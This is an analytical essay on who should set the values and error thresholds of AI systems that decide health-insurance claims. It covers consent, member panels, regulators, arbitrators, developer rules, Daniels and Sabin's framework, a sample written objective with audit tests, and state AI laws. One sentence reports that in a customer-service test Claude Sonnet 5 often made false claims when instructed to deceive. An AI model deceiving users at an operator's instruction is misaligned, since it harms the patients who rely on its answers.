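Many customers have little choice of insurer, which weakens an insurer's argument that they consented. American employers usually pick the health plan or offer a short list, so an employee who dislikes the insurer's claims software may have to give up the employer's contribution or change jobs to avoid it. David Hume rejected a similar argument about government in 1748. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

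Customers who can choose rarely read the terms. In 1960 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that a person who signs a standard form specifically agrees to only a few things, such as the price and the type of product, and gives general assent to the other terms, provided they are not unreasonable or indecent. This is a sensible account of how anyone can consent to a fifty-page policy. But under it, the insurer may fill in the details only within limits that someone else must decide.

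Automated decisions make consent even harder. The payment threshold, the model's instructions and the choice of training data don't normally appear in the policy, so even a customer who read every page could not have agreed to them. An insurer could get better consent from people who have another plan to go to by explaining these choices before they enrol and letting them leave without penalty if it later makes the system stricter.

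Another option is to ask what people would have agreed to under fair conditions, as in Dworkin's prudent-insurance test. But Dworkin pointed out in a 1973 article on John Rawls's theory of justice that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Although the test can help show that an insurer's rule is fair, it can't show that the members authorised the insurer to make it.

### Policyholders acting together

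The policyholders of a mutual insurer own the company, so no outside shareholders profit when it refuses a valid claim. Policyholders fund wrongful payments through their premiums and also suffer the wrongful denials, so they have a better reason than anyone else to take both seriously.

In practice, ownership gives members little control, since few of them vote and managers run the claims department. State Farm is a mutual insurer, yet in a Utah case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2003, a jury heard evidence that it had a national scheme to meet financial goals by limiting claim payments. The court overturned the jury's $145 million punitive award as excessive, but said State Farm's handling of the claims in the case merited no praise.

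Even an active membership could treat a minority badly. Suppose 50 people in a pool of 100,000 need a $40,000 treatment each year. Covering it would cost each member $20 a year. Someone who didn't know whether they would need the treatment might consider $20 a fair price to insure against a 1-in-2,000 chance of a $40,000 bill. But if the illness is inherited and everyone knows who has it, the other 99,950 members can each save $20 by voting against coverage.

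A discussion among randomly chosen members might work better than a vote, because the participants would have to give one another reasons. Governments have tried this through citizens' assemblies, but Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, conclude that there is no evidence yet that assemblies reliably improve decisions. They accept that outsiders can notice what experts miss. In their imagined example, a few participants demand limousines to take them to dialysis. Officials consider ordinary taxis as a compromise and discover that these cost less than the ambulances they were using. But in a real consultation in Oregon in the late 1980s, citizens gave vasectomies priority over hip replacements.

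They also doubt that assemblies are always worth the money. One version, in which 10 to 25 people meet over several weekends, costs £30,000 to £100,000. For an insurer with 100,000 members, that is at most £1 each, so cost is a weak objection here. A panel may also be better suited to setting a payment threshold than to many other health questions, since members know at least as much as the insurer about how bad it is to go without care. The panel should include several of the insurer's members. The philosopher Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, discusses a study of two Ontario committees that advised on new treatments. The single lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

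### Legislatures and regulators

Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, argue that politicians should have the final say over the criteria for sharing out scarce care, such as intensive-care beds. They reason that science can in principle settle disagreements about facts, but reasonable people recognise no comparable method for settling disagreements about values. Since citizens are equals and the decision affects all of them, a fair solution is to let them elect representatives who decide and then answer for the result. They add that parliaments already make value judgments when they divide money between health care and education, so it would be inconsistent to accept politicians' authority there and reject it for decisions between patients.

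In Battisti and Mannelli's proposal, experts in medicine, ethics and law advise the politicians but don't vote. The experts also make sure that the chosen criteria are lawful, workable and consistent with the evidence, which is meant to prevent disastrous choices. Battisti and Mannelli argue that the subject isn't too technical for politicians, because people can understand the values involved without specialist training. This seems right for claims. A legislator doesn't need to know oncology to have a view on whether wrongly refusing a cancer scan is three times as bad as wrongly paying for one.

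The argument assumes a public health system in which every citizen has a claim on the same resources, so it applies more directly to Medicare than to a private insurer. But private coverage also depends on the state. Courts enforce the contracts, tax breaks subsidise employer plans, and federal law limits what members of those plans can recover when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay.

A more serious problem is that lawmakers may not use their authority. Legislation is slow, insurers lobby against rules they dislike, and statutes often leave phrases like "medically necessary" for others to interpret. An agency can act faster, but it may hand the choice to private companies. The Government Accountability Office concluded that CMS had in effect done this with WISeR.

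### Clinicians

The doctor treating a patient knows more about her condition than anyone at the insurer. The doctor also has a professional duty to her, which is a good reason to trust the doctor over a company that saves money by refusing care. However, doctors have another duty, under a widely used professional charter, to help distribute resources fairly, and this can conflict with their duty to the patient.

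Battisti and Mannelli object that if each doctor chose the criteria, two similar patients could get different answers because their doctors had different values, and nobody would examine those values. This could happen often, since the physicians disagreed on about half of the medical dilemmas described earlier. A group of doctors could agree on criteria in advance and publish them, as an Italian society of intensive-care doctors did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Shared criteria make decisions more consistent, but medical training still doesn't qualify the group to justify trade-offs between patients. Doctors who are paid per procedure also have a financial interest.

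Battisti and Mannelli separate setting the criteria from applying them, which is a useful way to limit the role of clinicians. A physician is the right person to judge how likely the rehabilitation patient is to fall on her stairs, but how much the other members should pay to reduce that risk is not a medical question. The separation won't be complete, because no set of criteria covers every case and the physician will have to use some discretion.

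### Neutral adjudicators

An arbitrator is a private judge who decides a dispute instead of a court. The main reason to give an arbitrator authority over unclear terms is that a good one, unlike the insurer, the patient and her doctor, has no money at stake.

Arbitrators have begun to use AI themselves. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. Its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited the tool to two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. The association's web page *AI Arbitrator* now also lists commercial disputes of the same kind, but not patients' disputes with their health plans.

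Both parties must opt in, or the case goes through ordinary arbitration. They submit their arguments and evidence, and the software summarises the material for them to check and correct. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can revise before issuing the final version. The parties see the summaries and the final award, but not the software's analysis or draft.

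The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35% to 45% and reaches decisions 20% to 25% faster. These figures are based on a short record. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026.

A human signature doesn't guarantee that a human made the value judgments. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that arbitrators may come to approve the software's reasoning instead of doing their own. *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, noted that the association had published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. Because the parties never see the draft, they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

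Neutrality between the parties also doesn't make the standards neutral. The developers trained the tool on the association's past construction awards, so it may repeat whatever assumptions earlier arbitrators made about who should bear a loss. Awards are often confidential, as Gorer points out, which makes those assumptions hard for outsiders to examine. Many disputes about medical necessity are both complex and subjective, and the association answered "Not yet" in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* when asked whether the tool suits cases of either kind.

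Still, unlike most patients, two companies that opt in know what they are agreeing to and can refuse. An insurer that copied the tool could easily lose this informed, voluntary consent by putting the agreement to use it in the policy's fine print. To preserve it, the insurer would have to ask the patient after a dispute arises and offer ordinary human review if she declines.

Arbitration covers only the people who dispute a decision. A payment threshold also affects everyone who accepts a denial, so an arbitrator who decides cases one at a time is badly placed to choose the threshold.

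### The developers of the underlying model

Developers influence the values of a claims system even if nobody has authorised them to, because training gives a language model certain leanings. The best reason to give developers some formal say is that they can set minimum standards for every company that uses the model, which an insurer can't change by rewriting its own instructions.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should treat the operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer. An operator can confine Claude to certain tasks and restrict what it discusses without giving a reason, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate one. But the operator can't turn Claude against its users. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should direct them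 to emergency help if a life is at risk. It should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests, or help with illegal acts against them, such as unlawful discrimination.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, calls the operator the "developer". It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, the developer's instructions second and the user's third. Developers can change many default behaviours but not the highest-ranking rules, which include complying with the law. In the February 2025 edition, honesty had weaker protection than in Anthropic's document, because it was a default that a developer could override with an explicit instruction. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since.

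Suppose a patient asks her insurer's chatbot, which runs on Claude, whether she can still appeal. She is a user and the insurer is an operator, so under Anthropic's rules the insurer can't have Claude tell her that the deadline has passed when it hasn't. A harder case is an instruction not to mention independent review unless she asks. Operators may restrict topics, but she could lose money she is owed if she never learns that the review exists.

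If the model instead reads her file in the background, the user is a nurse at the insurer rather than her, or there may be no user. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards people in her position, but not represent their interests. Neither company's document sets a payment threshold or specifies how generously to interpret "medically necessary", so the insurer still makes the choices that matter most to her.

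Separate usage policies add some protection. In October 2025, OpenAI prohibited customers from automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review insurance decisions, but since September 2025 only when the model's output goes to consumers. This excludes much of an insurer's internal work.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. In the customer-service test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 often made false claims when it was instructed to deceive, although Anthropic's rules forbid this.

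The main objection to giving developers more authority is that patients cannot hold them accountable. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so one developer's view of what counts as necessary care could affect patients at many insurers. Anthropic and OpenAI have experimented with public consultation. In 2023, Anthropic used the views of about 1,000 Americans to write rules for an experimental model, and in 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about its Model Spec. Neither consultation was about insurance, and the companies kept the final decision. Developers have a good case for forbidding deception and illegal conduct everywhere, but a much weaker one for deciding how an insurance pool should spend its members' money.

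### The legitimacy problem for insurers

Since every candidate is open to a serious objection, how the values are chosen may matter as much as who chooses them. Norman Daniels and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed this idea in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), when private American insurers were deciding which treatments to refuse. They asked why a patient who thinks a refusal is wrong should accept the insurer's authority to make it, a question they called the legitimacy problem.

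One response is to agree on principles first. Daniels notes that several countries set up national commissions to do this, but that critics found the resulting principles too general and unclear to use. People reasonably disagree about how much priority to give the worst off, and about whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one. Daniels and Sabin thought that people who disagree about these questions could still agree on a fair procedure, which they called accountability for reasonableness. Rid's *Justice and procedure* sets out its four conditions.

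*Publicity.* The insurer must make its decisions about limits, and the reasons for them, public. For an automated system, this would include the payment threshold, the weights behind it, the instructions given to any language model and the outcome that any predictive model was trained to predict. The insurer may not know what its system has learned, so it should also publish test results, such as how often the system approves otherwise identical files from different groups. Publishing the criteria lets hospitals tailor their notes to them, but Medicare already publishes its coverage criteria, and patients need to see a rule to challenge it.

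The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting members' varied needs on a reasonable budget. An insurer could refuse an expensive scan because a cheaper one works as well, but not because similar patients rarely appeal or because a manager's bonus depends on the quarterly total. Predictive models can also fail this condition, because a correlation, such as one between a hospital's name and past payments, is not a reason the insurer can give the patient.

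People must be able to appeal a decision, and the insurer must be willing to revise its rules in response to new evidence and arguments. If the system denied a claim because of a bad threshold or a misleading instruction, the insurer must fix that setting as well as the patient's result, or the system will deny the next similar claim too.

The *enforcement* condition says that voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the insurer meets the other conditions. For a claims system, the enforcer needs the power to order changes and access to the code, the instructions, and the files on decisions that nobody appealed. An insurer could meet this condition voluntarily, but patients would have more reason to trust an outside regulator.

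*Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) reported that public health systems in Canada, the UK, New Zealand and Sweden were explicitly applying the framework, as were parts of the American system such as Kaiser Permanente. They used it to decide questions such as whether to fund a new drug. No committee could deliberate over every insurance claim, so an insurer would have to apply the framework's four conditions to the rules and settings of its software.

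Daniels hoped that decision-makers would develop good reasons over time as they dealt with real cases, much as judges do, so he did not require them to state their principles in advance. But software needs a threshold or an instruction on its first day, and then applies it to thousands of people. An insurer could get closer to Daniels's approach by treating the first settings as provisional, starting with a small number of claims, and having a panel review the hard cases before the system expands.

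### When people disagree about what is relevant

The relevance condition has attracted the most criticism, since it has to exclude bad reasons without assuming an answer to the original disagreement. Rid argues that one of Daniels's definitions is circular because it defines relevant reasons as those that fair-minded people accept, and fair-minded people as those who look for reasons they can accept as relevant to meeting health needs fairly. Another version requires the reasons to concern meeting health needs "fairly", but people understand fairness in different ways.

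Rid illustrates the problem with an expensive chemotherapy that gives about 60% of patients with no other options two more months of life. One side wants to save the money for treatments that do more good, and the other wants to give desperate patients a last chance. Both reasons are clearly relevant, and they lead to opposite decisions. Likewise, the rehabilitation patient's safety at home is a relevant reason to pay for another week in the hospital, and the cost to other members is a relevant reason not to.

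Friedman (2008), in *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness*, thinks whole kinds of reasons should not be excluded at the start. Friedman would let people offer any reason, including one based on religious authority, and would judge each one by its consistency, plausibility and power to explain. The public would also take part at every stage. This avoids an argument over what people may say, but somebody still has to decide which reasons are plausible. *The ethical canary*, a paper on health priorities, adds that people can reasonably disagree about what makes a procedure fair, as they do about the outcome.

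Defenders can accept a weaker standard. Battisti and Mannelli suggest that a relevant reason must at least be impartial, rest on clearly stated assumptions, contain no logical fallacy and not contradict the evidence. Several opposing reasons can pass this test, but it still helps, because an insurer that wants to keep a rule linked to how likely patients are to appeal would struggle to defend it in public as impartial.

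Rid accepts that a fair procedure may leave several acceptable outcomes and proposes stricter conditions for choosing among them. One is consistency. An insurer shouldn't approve the chemotherapy in the first half of the year and refuse it to similar patients in the second half because it now weighs the reasons differently. A claims system could do this after a model update that nobody intended as a policy change. Rid also wants decision-makers to be impartial enough to balance competing claims, which WISeR's pay formula makes hard to achieve.

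Everyone on a panel can be satisfied with a rule that harms a group none of them considered. Heinrichs argues that Daniels and Sabin's approach needs amending for this reason, and draws on research into algorithmic fairness. For instance, a panel might accept predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need without realising that this disadvantages Black patients. Even a good discussion may not reveal this, so someone has to measure the rule's effects and report the results to the panel.

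### Fair principles for automated decisions

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, takes up the same problem for algorithms in general, starting from the idea that organisations owe people a justification for automated decisions about them. But a justification has to appeal to some standard, and the organisation and the person may not share one. An insurer might say its model is accurate on average, while the patient thinks averages are the wrong basis for deciding her case. Binns turns to public reason, the democratic ideal that people who exercise power over others should justify it by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook.

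Requiring public reasons would stop an insurer from ending the argument with "the model gave you a low score". The insurer would have to defend using that score, including the choice of what to predict and how much error to tolerate. One objection is that philosophers developed public reason mainly for the state, and a private company doesn't normally owe the public a defence of its preferences, just as a restaurant doesn't have to justify its menu. But an insurer that has already taken someone's premiums and controls her access to surgery has power over her that a restaurant lacks.

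Public reason has the same problem as the relevance condition, because reasonable people may find several incompatible rules acceptable. For example, equal accuracy and equal approval rates across groups are both defensible standards of fairness, but an insurer often can't meet both. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong treats the choice between such standards as a political question that engineers can't settle alone, and uses Daniels and Sabin's conditions to settle it.

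In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued that the main task for theorists of alignment (getting an AI system to act on the right goals or values) is to find fair principles rather than to identify the true moral theory. People hold different moral beliefs, and even someone who had found the truth might be unable to convince everyone else. If that person built the theory into a powerful system anyway, others would have to live under values they had good reason to reject.

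Gabriel considered three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for principles that people with different beliefs already share, as many people share a belief in basic human rights. People might agree that a claims system should never lie to a patient, but they probably wouldn't agree on a payment threshold. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, much as Dworkin did for health insurance. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or a similar method. This can produce a specific threshold, but it could leave the 50 members with the inherited illness without coverage.

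Fairness is itself a moral idea, so Gabriel has partly just moved the disagreement to what is fair. But people who can't agree on whether to fund a last-chance treatment can often agree that the company selling it shouldn't have the deciding vote, and that agreement is enough to rule out some procedures.

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which rejects the view that a system is aligned if it does what its user or owner intends. They also argue that being helpful, honest and harmless is not enough, because that standard gives too little guidance when parties have competing interests, and because nobody has justified it to the people it affects. In their view, a system should follow principles that come from a fair process, and those principles can differ between settings. A claims system that perfectly carried out its insurer's instructions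 could therefore still be misaligned if the insurer had no justification to offer the patients whose claims it refused.

The idea that principles can vary with the setting is a good reason not to let one group choose all the values for insurance claims. Lawmakers could decide who bears the burden of proof and how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful payment, at least for care that people can't safely do without. An insurer could then propose more detailed rules, clinicians could check the medical assumptions, and a panel of members could question the trade-offs. If the panel and the insurer disagreed, a mutual insurer could put the question to a vote of its members. Where people can't choose their plan, a public regulator has a stronger right to make the final decision than the insurer, because voters can at least replace the politicians who appoint the regulator.

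## How can the choice be written down and made binding?

However an insurer, its regulator and its members divide up the choice, the result must be written so that engineers can implement it and auditors can check it. A written objective is a document that states the system's aim, how it weighs the two kinds of error and how it treats unclear wording. The sample below is for an invented health plan that sells individual policies in one American state. Its numbers are illustrative, and a plan with different members could reasonably choose others.

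### A sample written objective

1. Aim: The plan pays every claim that the contract covers and refuses the rest. Neither software nor staff consider the plan's profits, its spending so far this year or how likely the patient is to appeal.
2. Errors: A wrongful denial counts as three times as bad as a wrongful payment of the same size. When the facts are in doubt, the plan therefore pays if the probability of coverage is above 0.25. That probability means the chance that an independent physician with the complete file would find that the contract covers the claim. Software and staff use the same threshold.
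3. Unclear wording: If a term has two reasonable readings, the plan uses the one that favours the patient, logs the clause and rewrites it for the next policy year. "Medically necessary" takes in anything about the patient's home that affects whether the treatment will be safe or will work.
4. People: Software may approve a request. Only a physician who practises in the relevant field may refuse one on medical grounds, after reading the original records. If a document is missing, the plan asks for it twice before refusing.
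5. Pay: Nobody's pay, bonus or target depends on the number of denials, the money saved or agreement with the software. Vendors receive a fixed fee per case, less $300 for each wrongful denial and $100 for each wrongful payment that auditors find. Auditors check the same share of denials and approvals.
6. Approval: A panel of 15 randomly chosen members recommended the weights, and the board adopted them. Any change to the aim, the weights or the reading of unclear terms goes back to both.
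7. Review: The plan reviews this document every year, and repeats its tests before it changes a model, an instruction or a coverage rule. It publishes the document and the test results.

The threshold is 0.25 because the formula given earlier gives 1 / (1 + 3). It covers only doubts about facts, since the third part deals with doubts about wording. A plan might also set a higher threshold for risky surgery, which can injure a patient who didn't need it. If an employer funds the plan, the employer would have to approve the document, and the law might allow either reading of an unclear term.

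### Testing each part

An auditor can't measure whether a plan follows the rule "Pay what the contract covers" until somebody establishes what the contract covers. Independent physicians would have to do that through the kind of blind review described earlier. If 10% of the plan's denials are wrong, a sample of 400 denials would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true rate. The ban on irrelevant considerations is easier to test. The auditor can add the plan's spending for the year to half the copies of a doubtful file and check whether the decisions differ.

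To check the threshold, an auditor should test both the software's ratings and the staff's decisions. Physicians who review claims rated at about 0.25 should find that the contract covers roughly a quarter of them. With 300 such claims, the auditor could detect an error of about five percentage points. The auditor should also give doubtful claims to the staff, because a physician who asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be valid is using a threshold of 0.5 and will refuse claims that the plan has promised to pay.

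The auditor can test how the system treats unclear wording by mixing clauses that courts have found ambiguous with clauses that nobody disputes. The system should flag only the ambiguous ones. The auditor can test the definition of medical necessity with the two files for the rehabilitation patient, one that mentions the stairs and one that doesn't. Access logs show whether the physician opened the original records before refusing, and the plan's correspondence shows whether the plan asked twice for a missing document.

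For the rules on pay, an auditor reads the contracts and works out what a vendor gains from one more denial. Under the sample's terms, a vendor that wants to keep its deductions low should refuse a claim only when

*p* × $300 < (1 − *p*) × $100,

which means when *p* is below 0.25, so the vendor's interest matches the plan's threshold. The match depends on auditors checking denials and approvals at the same rate. If they checked 10% of denials and only 1% of approvals, the expected deduction would be $30 for a wrongful denial and $1 for a wrongful payment. The vendor would then do best by approving any claim with more than about a 3% chance of being valid.

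The last two parts need only good records. An auditor compares the settings in the running software with those the board adopted, and checks that each model update has a test result from before its release. This could be a lot of work. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools and consider meaningful oversight of so many unrealistic. Such an insurer would have to start with the tools that can lead to a refusal, for which Mello and colleagues also recommend the closest scrutiny.

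### Giving the document legal force

An insurer can ignore a document on its own website unless somebody can make it comply. The simplest remedy is to put the objective into the policy, so that a patient can sue for breach of contract. The remaining claims in the Minnesota lawsuit over nH Predict rest on a promise of this kind in the plan documents. KFF points out that every state also bans unfair or deceptive business practices. State attorneys general enforce those laws, and an insurer that advertised a threshold of 0.25 but ran its software at 0.6 would be an obvious target, although some states leave complaints about insurers to their insurance regulator.

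Holding insurers to their published promises has no effect on those that publish none. If disclosure is voluntary, the insurers with the least to hide will probably disclose the most, and patients will learn little about the others. Legislators or regulators therefore have good reason to require a written objective. American rules on AI in claims mostly cover other matters.

| Instrument | What it controls | Who enforces it | Does it reach the objective? |
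|---|---|---|---|
| Published coverage criteria | How the insurer reads coverage terms | Medicare and state regulators | Partly: the wording, but rarely the weights |
| A qualified human for denials | Who makes a medical refusal | State regulators; Medicare and Medicaid for their own plans | No |
| Regulators' examinations | Records, testing and management | State insurance examiners | Only if the examiner asks about it |
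| Safety checks before use | Whether software works as its maker intends | The Food and Drug Administration, under one proposal | Only if the reviewer sets a standard for errors |
| A duty to act in members' interest | Whose interests count | The Labor Department and members, through the courts | Yes, in general terms |
| Limits on pay tied to denials | Rewards for staff and vendors | Federal and state agencies | Yes, by removing a competing aim |
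| Policyholder or public panels | The weights and the hard cases | Whoever gives the panel its powers | Yes, if the insurer must follow the result |

### A qualified human for every medical denial

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known American law on AI in coverage decisions. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the full text in a database of AI legislation. The law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. Software used to review requests must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, may not rely solely on data about groups, and must be open to inspection by the state. An insurer that refuses a request must explain its reasons and give the doctor the direct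 telephone number of the person responsible.

These protections are useful, but they let the physician use any threshold for refusing. She can refuse whenever she is less than 90% sure, or only when she is less than 25% sure, and comply with the law either way. The statute defines AI partly by a system's "explicit or implicit objectives", but it doesn't require an insurer to state them.

Two of its provisions come close to setting an objective, but they conflict. One requires insurers to revise their tools periodically to "maximize accuracy and reliability". If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, this gives wrongful payments and wrongful denials equal weight. The other forbids tools from directly or indirectly harming patients. Taken literally, that would justify almost any number of wrongful payments to prevent one harmful denial. The California Department of Insurance's *Use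 of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), its guidance for insurers, repeats the ban on harm without explaining how to reconcile it with the plan's budget. The guidance is more definite about discrimination, confirming that federal rules against bias in patient-care tools extend to prior authorization software and that insurers subject to those rules must keep looking for bias and reducing it.

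Other states have followed California, with important differences in wording. Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions in April 2026. Arizona requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four newer laws. Since July 2026, Iowa has allowed AI to do the first review but not to be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. From January 2027, Georgia requires a clinician to take part in the review before a denial and forbids AI to supersede that clinician's judgment, while Utah requires reviewers to exercise independent medical judgment. Washington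 requires a human reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

Colorado also passed a law for health insurers in 2026. According to its sponsors in EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare*, a qualified human must make the final decision whenever AI recommends a denial. Indiana restricted downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) reports that an Indiana insurer can't rely solely on a machine to downcode a claim for medical reasons unless a person has first reviewed the patient's record.

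A ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is fairly weak, because a reviewer can satisfy it just by signing the decision. Some bills don't require reviewers to do more. One pending in Oklahoma would require a qualified person to review each decision but not to exercise independent judgment. Mello and colleagues suggest a stricter rule. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without starting from an AI summary and recommended denial. Mello and colleagues accept that this would save less time.

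For the rehabilitation patient, the word "clinical" may matter more than the human reviewer. California's law directs the software to consider her "clinical" circumstances, and an insurer could argue that two flights of stairs aren't clinical. Pennsylvania's pending bills would also include nonclinical circumstances that the requesting doctor identifies. That is a small step towards an objective, because it settles what the decision is about.

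KFF notes that most of these laws cover decisions about medical necessity and don't necessarily reach administrative ones, such as whether the plan excludes a service. Insurers on HealthCare.gov gave administrative reasons for denying claims far more often than medical ones, and a system that denies a claim over a missing referral may not need a physician to review it. State laws also generally can't regulate employer plans that pay claims from their own funds, and these plans cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs.

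Federal rules fill some of these gaps. A 2023 regulation requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and have a health professional review medical denials. In Medicaid plans run by private insurers, an individual with appropriate expertise must make any decision to refuse care, though the rule doesn't mention AI. For employer plans, ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Labor Department hasn't yet explained what that means when software reviews them.

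### Disclosure and examinations

Publishing coverage criteria does more to settle the objective, because patients can see how the insurer interprets its vague terms. California insurers must file their criteria and procedures with the state and give them to anyone who asks. Medicare Advantage insurers must publish the internal criteria they rely on. But criteria usually specify what a patient must have, such as six weeks of failed physiotherapy, and not how sure the reviewer must be that she has it. One insurer could therefore approve an incomplete file that another insurer with identical criteria would deny.

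Other disclosure rules concern the use of AI itself. From January 2027, Utah insurers must tell the state how they use AI in authorization reviews and explain this on their websites in plain language. Washington insurers must report the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI aided. Some of this will be new information, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI, according to Mello and colleagues. But the Washington figure won't show how many denials were wrong. An insurer whose software flags only requests that should be denied could report a higher percentage than one whose software makes bad recommendations in a few cases. The figure would be far more useful if insurers also reported error rates from an independent sample.

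In December 2023, the NAIC, the national association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. The bulletin applies to every kind of state-regulated insurance, not just health insurance, and to claims as well as pricing. Under the bulletin, insurers should have written policies for their AI, test it, and keep control over the vendors that supply it. The bulletin's force comes from existing insurance law. It is neither a model law nor a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* explains.

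The NAIC's newer instrument is the set of questions for state examiners described earlier, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began testing it in 2026, and the NAIC planned to vote on version 7.0 at its meeting of November 14 to 17. Examiners can use it to ask for evidence, and according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026), insurers should be ready to show which decisions each system affects, how they tested it and who is accountable for it. The supplement is not a certification, a rating or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

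Version 7.0 improves on its predecessor by asking whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and which changes require a fresh validation. It also lists prior authorization as an example of a direct effect on consumers. But Legal 500 reports that the drafters removed a question, which industry groups had opposed, on testing for "proxy relationships", where a harmless-looking fact stands in for something like race. Given the trouble with cost-based risk scores, dropping this question was a poor choice. Examiners could still ask about proxies under other headings, and could also ask for the payment threshold.

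### Safety checks before use

Bulletins and examinations mostly catch problems after they have affected patients. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* sets out the argument of Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, for checking coverage software beforehand. Algorithms that hospitals use to diagnose and treat patients must pass review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but those that decide whether an insurer will pay for the treatment usually face no such test, even though an error by either can leave a patient without care. Oliva would require similar review of coverage software before insurers use it, and monitoring afterwards.

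The legal obstacle is that the FDA regulates medical devices, and coverage software may not be one. Oliva thinks the agency could treat software as a device if its intended use is to control access to treatment, or that Congress could change the definition. A change by Congress would be safer, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for the administrative support of health care facilities, with claims information and eligibility for health benefits as examples. Insurers would surely argue that their tools belong in the same category. Oliva adds in *How artificial intelligence controls your health insurance coverage* that Medicare and the states could themselves require independent testing for safety, accuracy and fairness.

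Testing in advance would catch some bad systems, including ones that predict cost when they claim to predict need. But a reviewer can't declare a coverage tool accurate enough without deciding how many wrongful denials are too many. The FDA has experience with similar trade-offs in diagnostic tests, where a missed cancer and a false alarm have different consequences, but it has no experience deciding what an insurance pool should pay for. The reviewer's job would be much easier if the insurer had to submit a written objective with the software, because the reviewer could then test the software against it.

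Oliva makes a related criticism of the existing state laws, which mostly leave insurers to define "medical necessity". An FDA review wouldn't necessarily change that, because a tool could pass by applying a harsh definition perfectly.

### Duties, pay and panels

ERISA's duty to act solely in members' interest covers the objective itself, but KFF reports that courts and regulators have rarely applied the duty to employer health plans, and that members who sued employers over it had not succeeded as of May 2026. A written objective could make the duty easier to enforce, because it is much easier to prove that an administrator approved a threshold of 0.9 than that it was disloyal in thousands of separate decisions.

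Federal rules under the Affordable Care Act forbid most private health plans from hiring, paying or promoting claims reviewers based on how likely they are to support denials. The rules refer to individuals, so they don't clearly cover a software company's fee. They also might not cover targets for how often reviewers agree with the software. Medicaid's broader rule for private plans covers companies as well as individuals, and forbids paying those who review care in a way that rewards them for denying medically necessary services.

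Traditional Medicare's WISeR pilot, by contrast, pays companies for denials that stand. Its defenders could reply that it rewards only the refusal of unnecessary care, and the Medicaid rule wouldn't forbid that. The sample objective therefore bans any payment based on the number of denials, so that nobody has to work out which denials were justified to know whether the contract is legal.

Panels of policyholders or citizens are the only instrument in the table designed to choose the weights, but they have little formal power in American insurance. Since July 2025, federal rules have required every state Medicaid programme to have a council of beneficiaries, but these councils only advise. A simple way for a regulator to give a panel more influence would be to require the insurer to publish the panel's recommended threshold beside its own and explain any difference.

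### Federal efforts to override state laws

Federal policy could weaken the state laws before they have much effect. President Trump's administration wants a single, light national standard for AI, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a proposal for legislation in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state AI laws.

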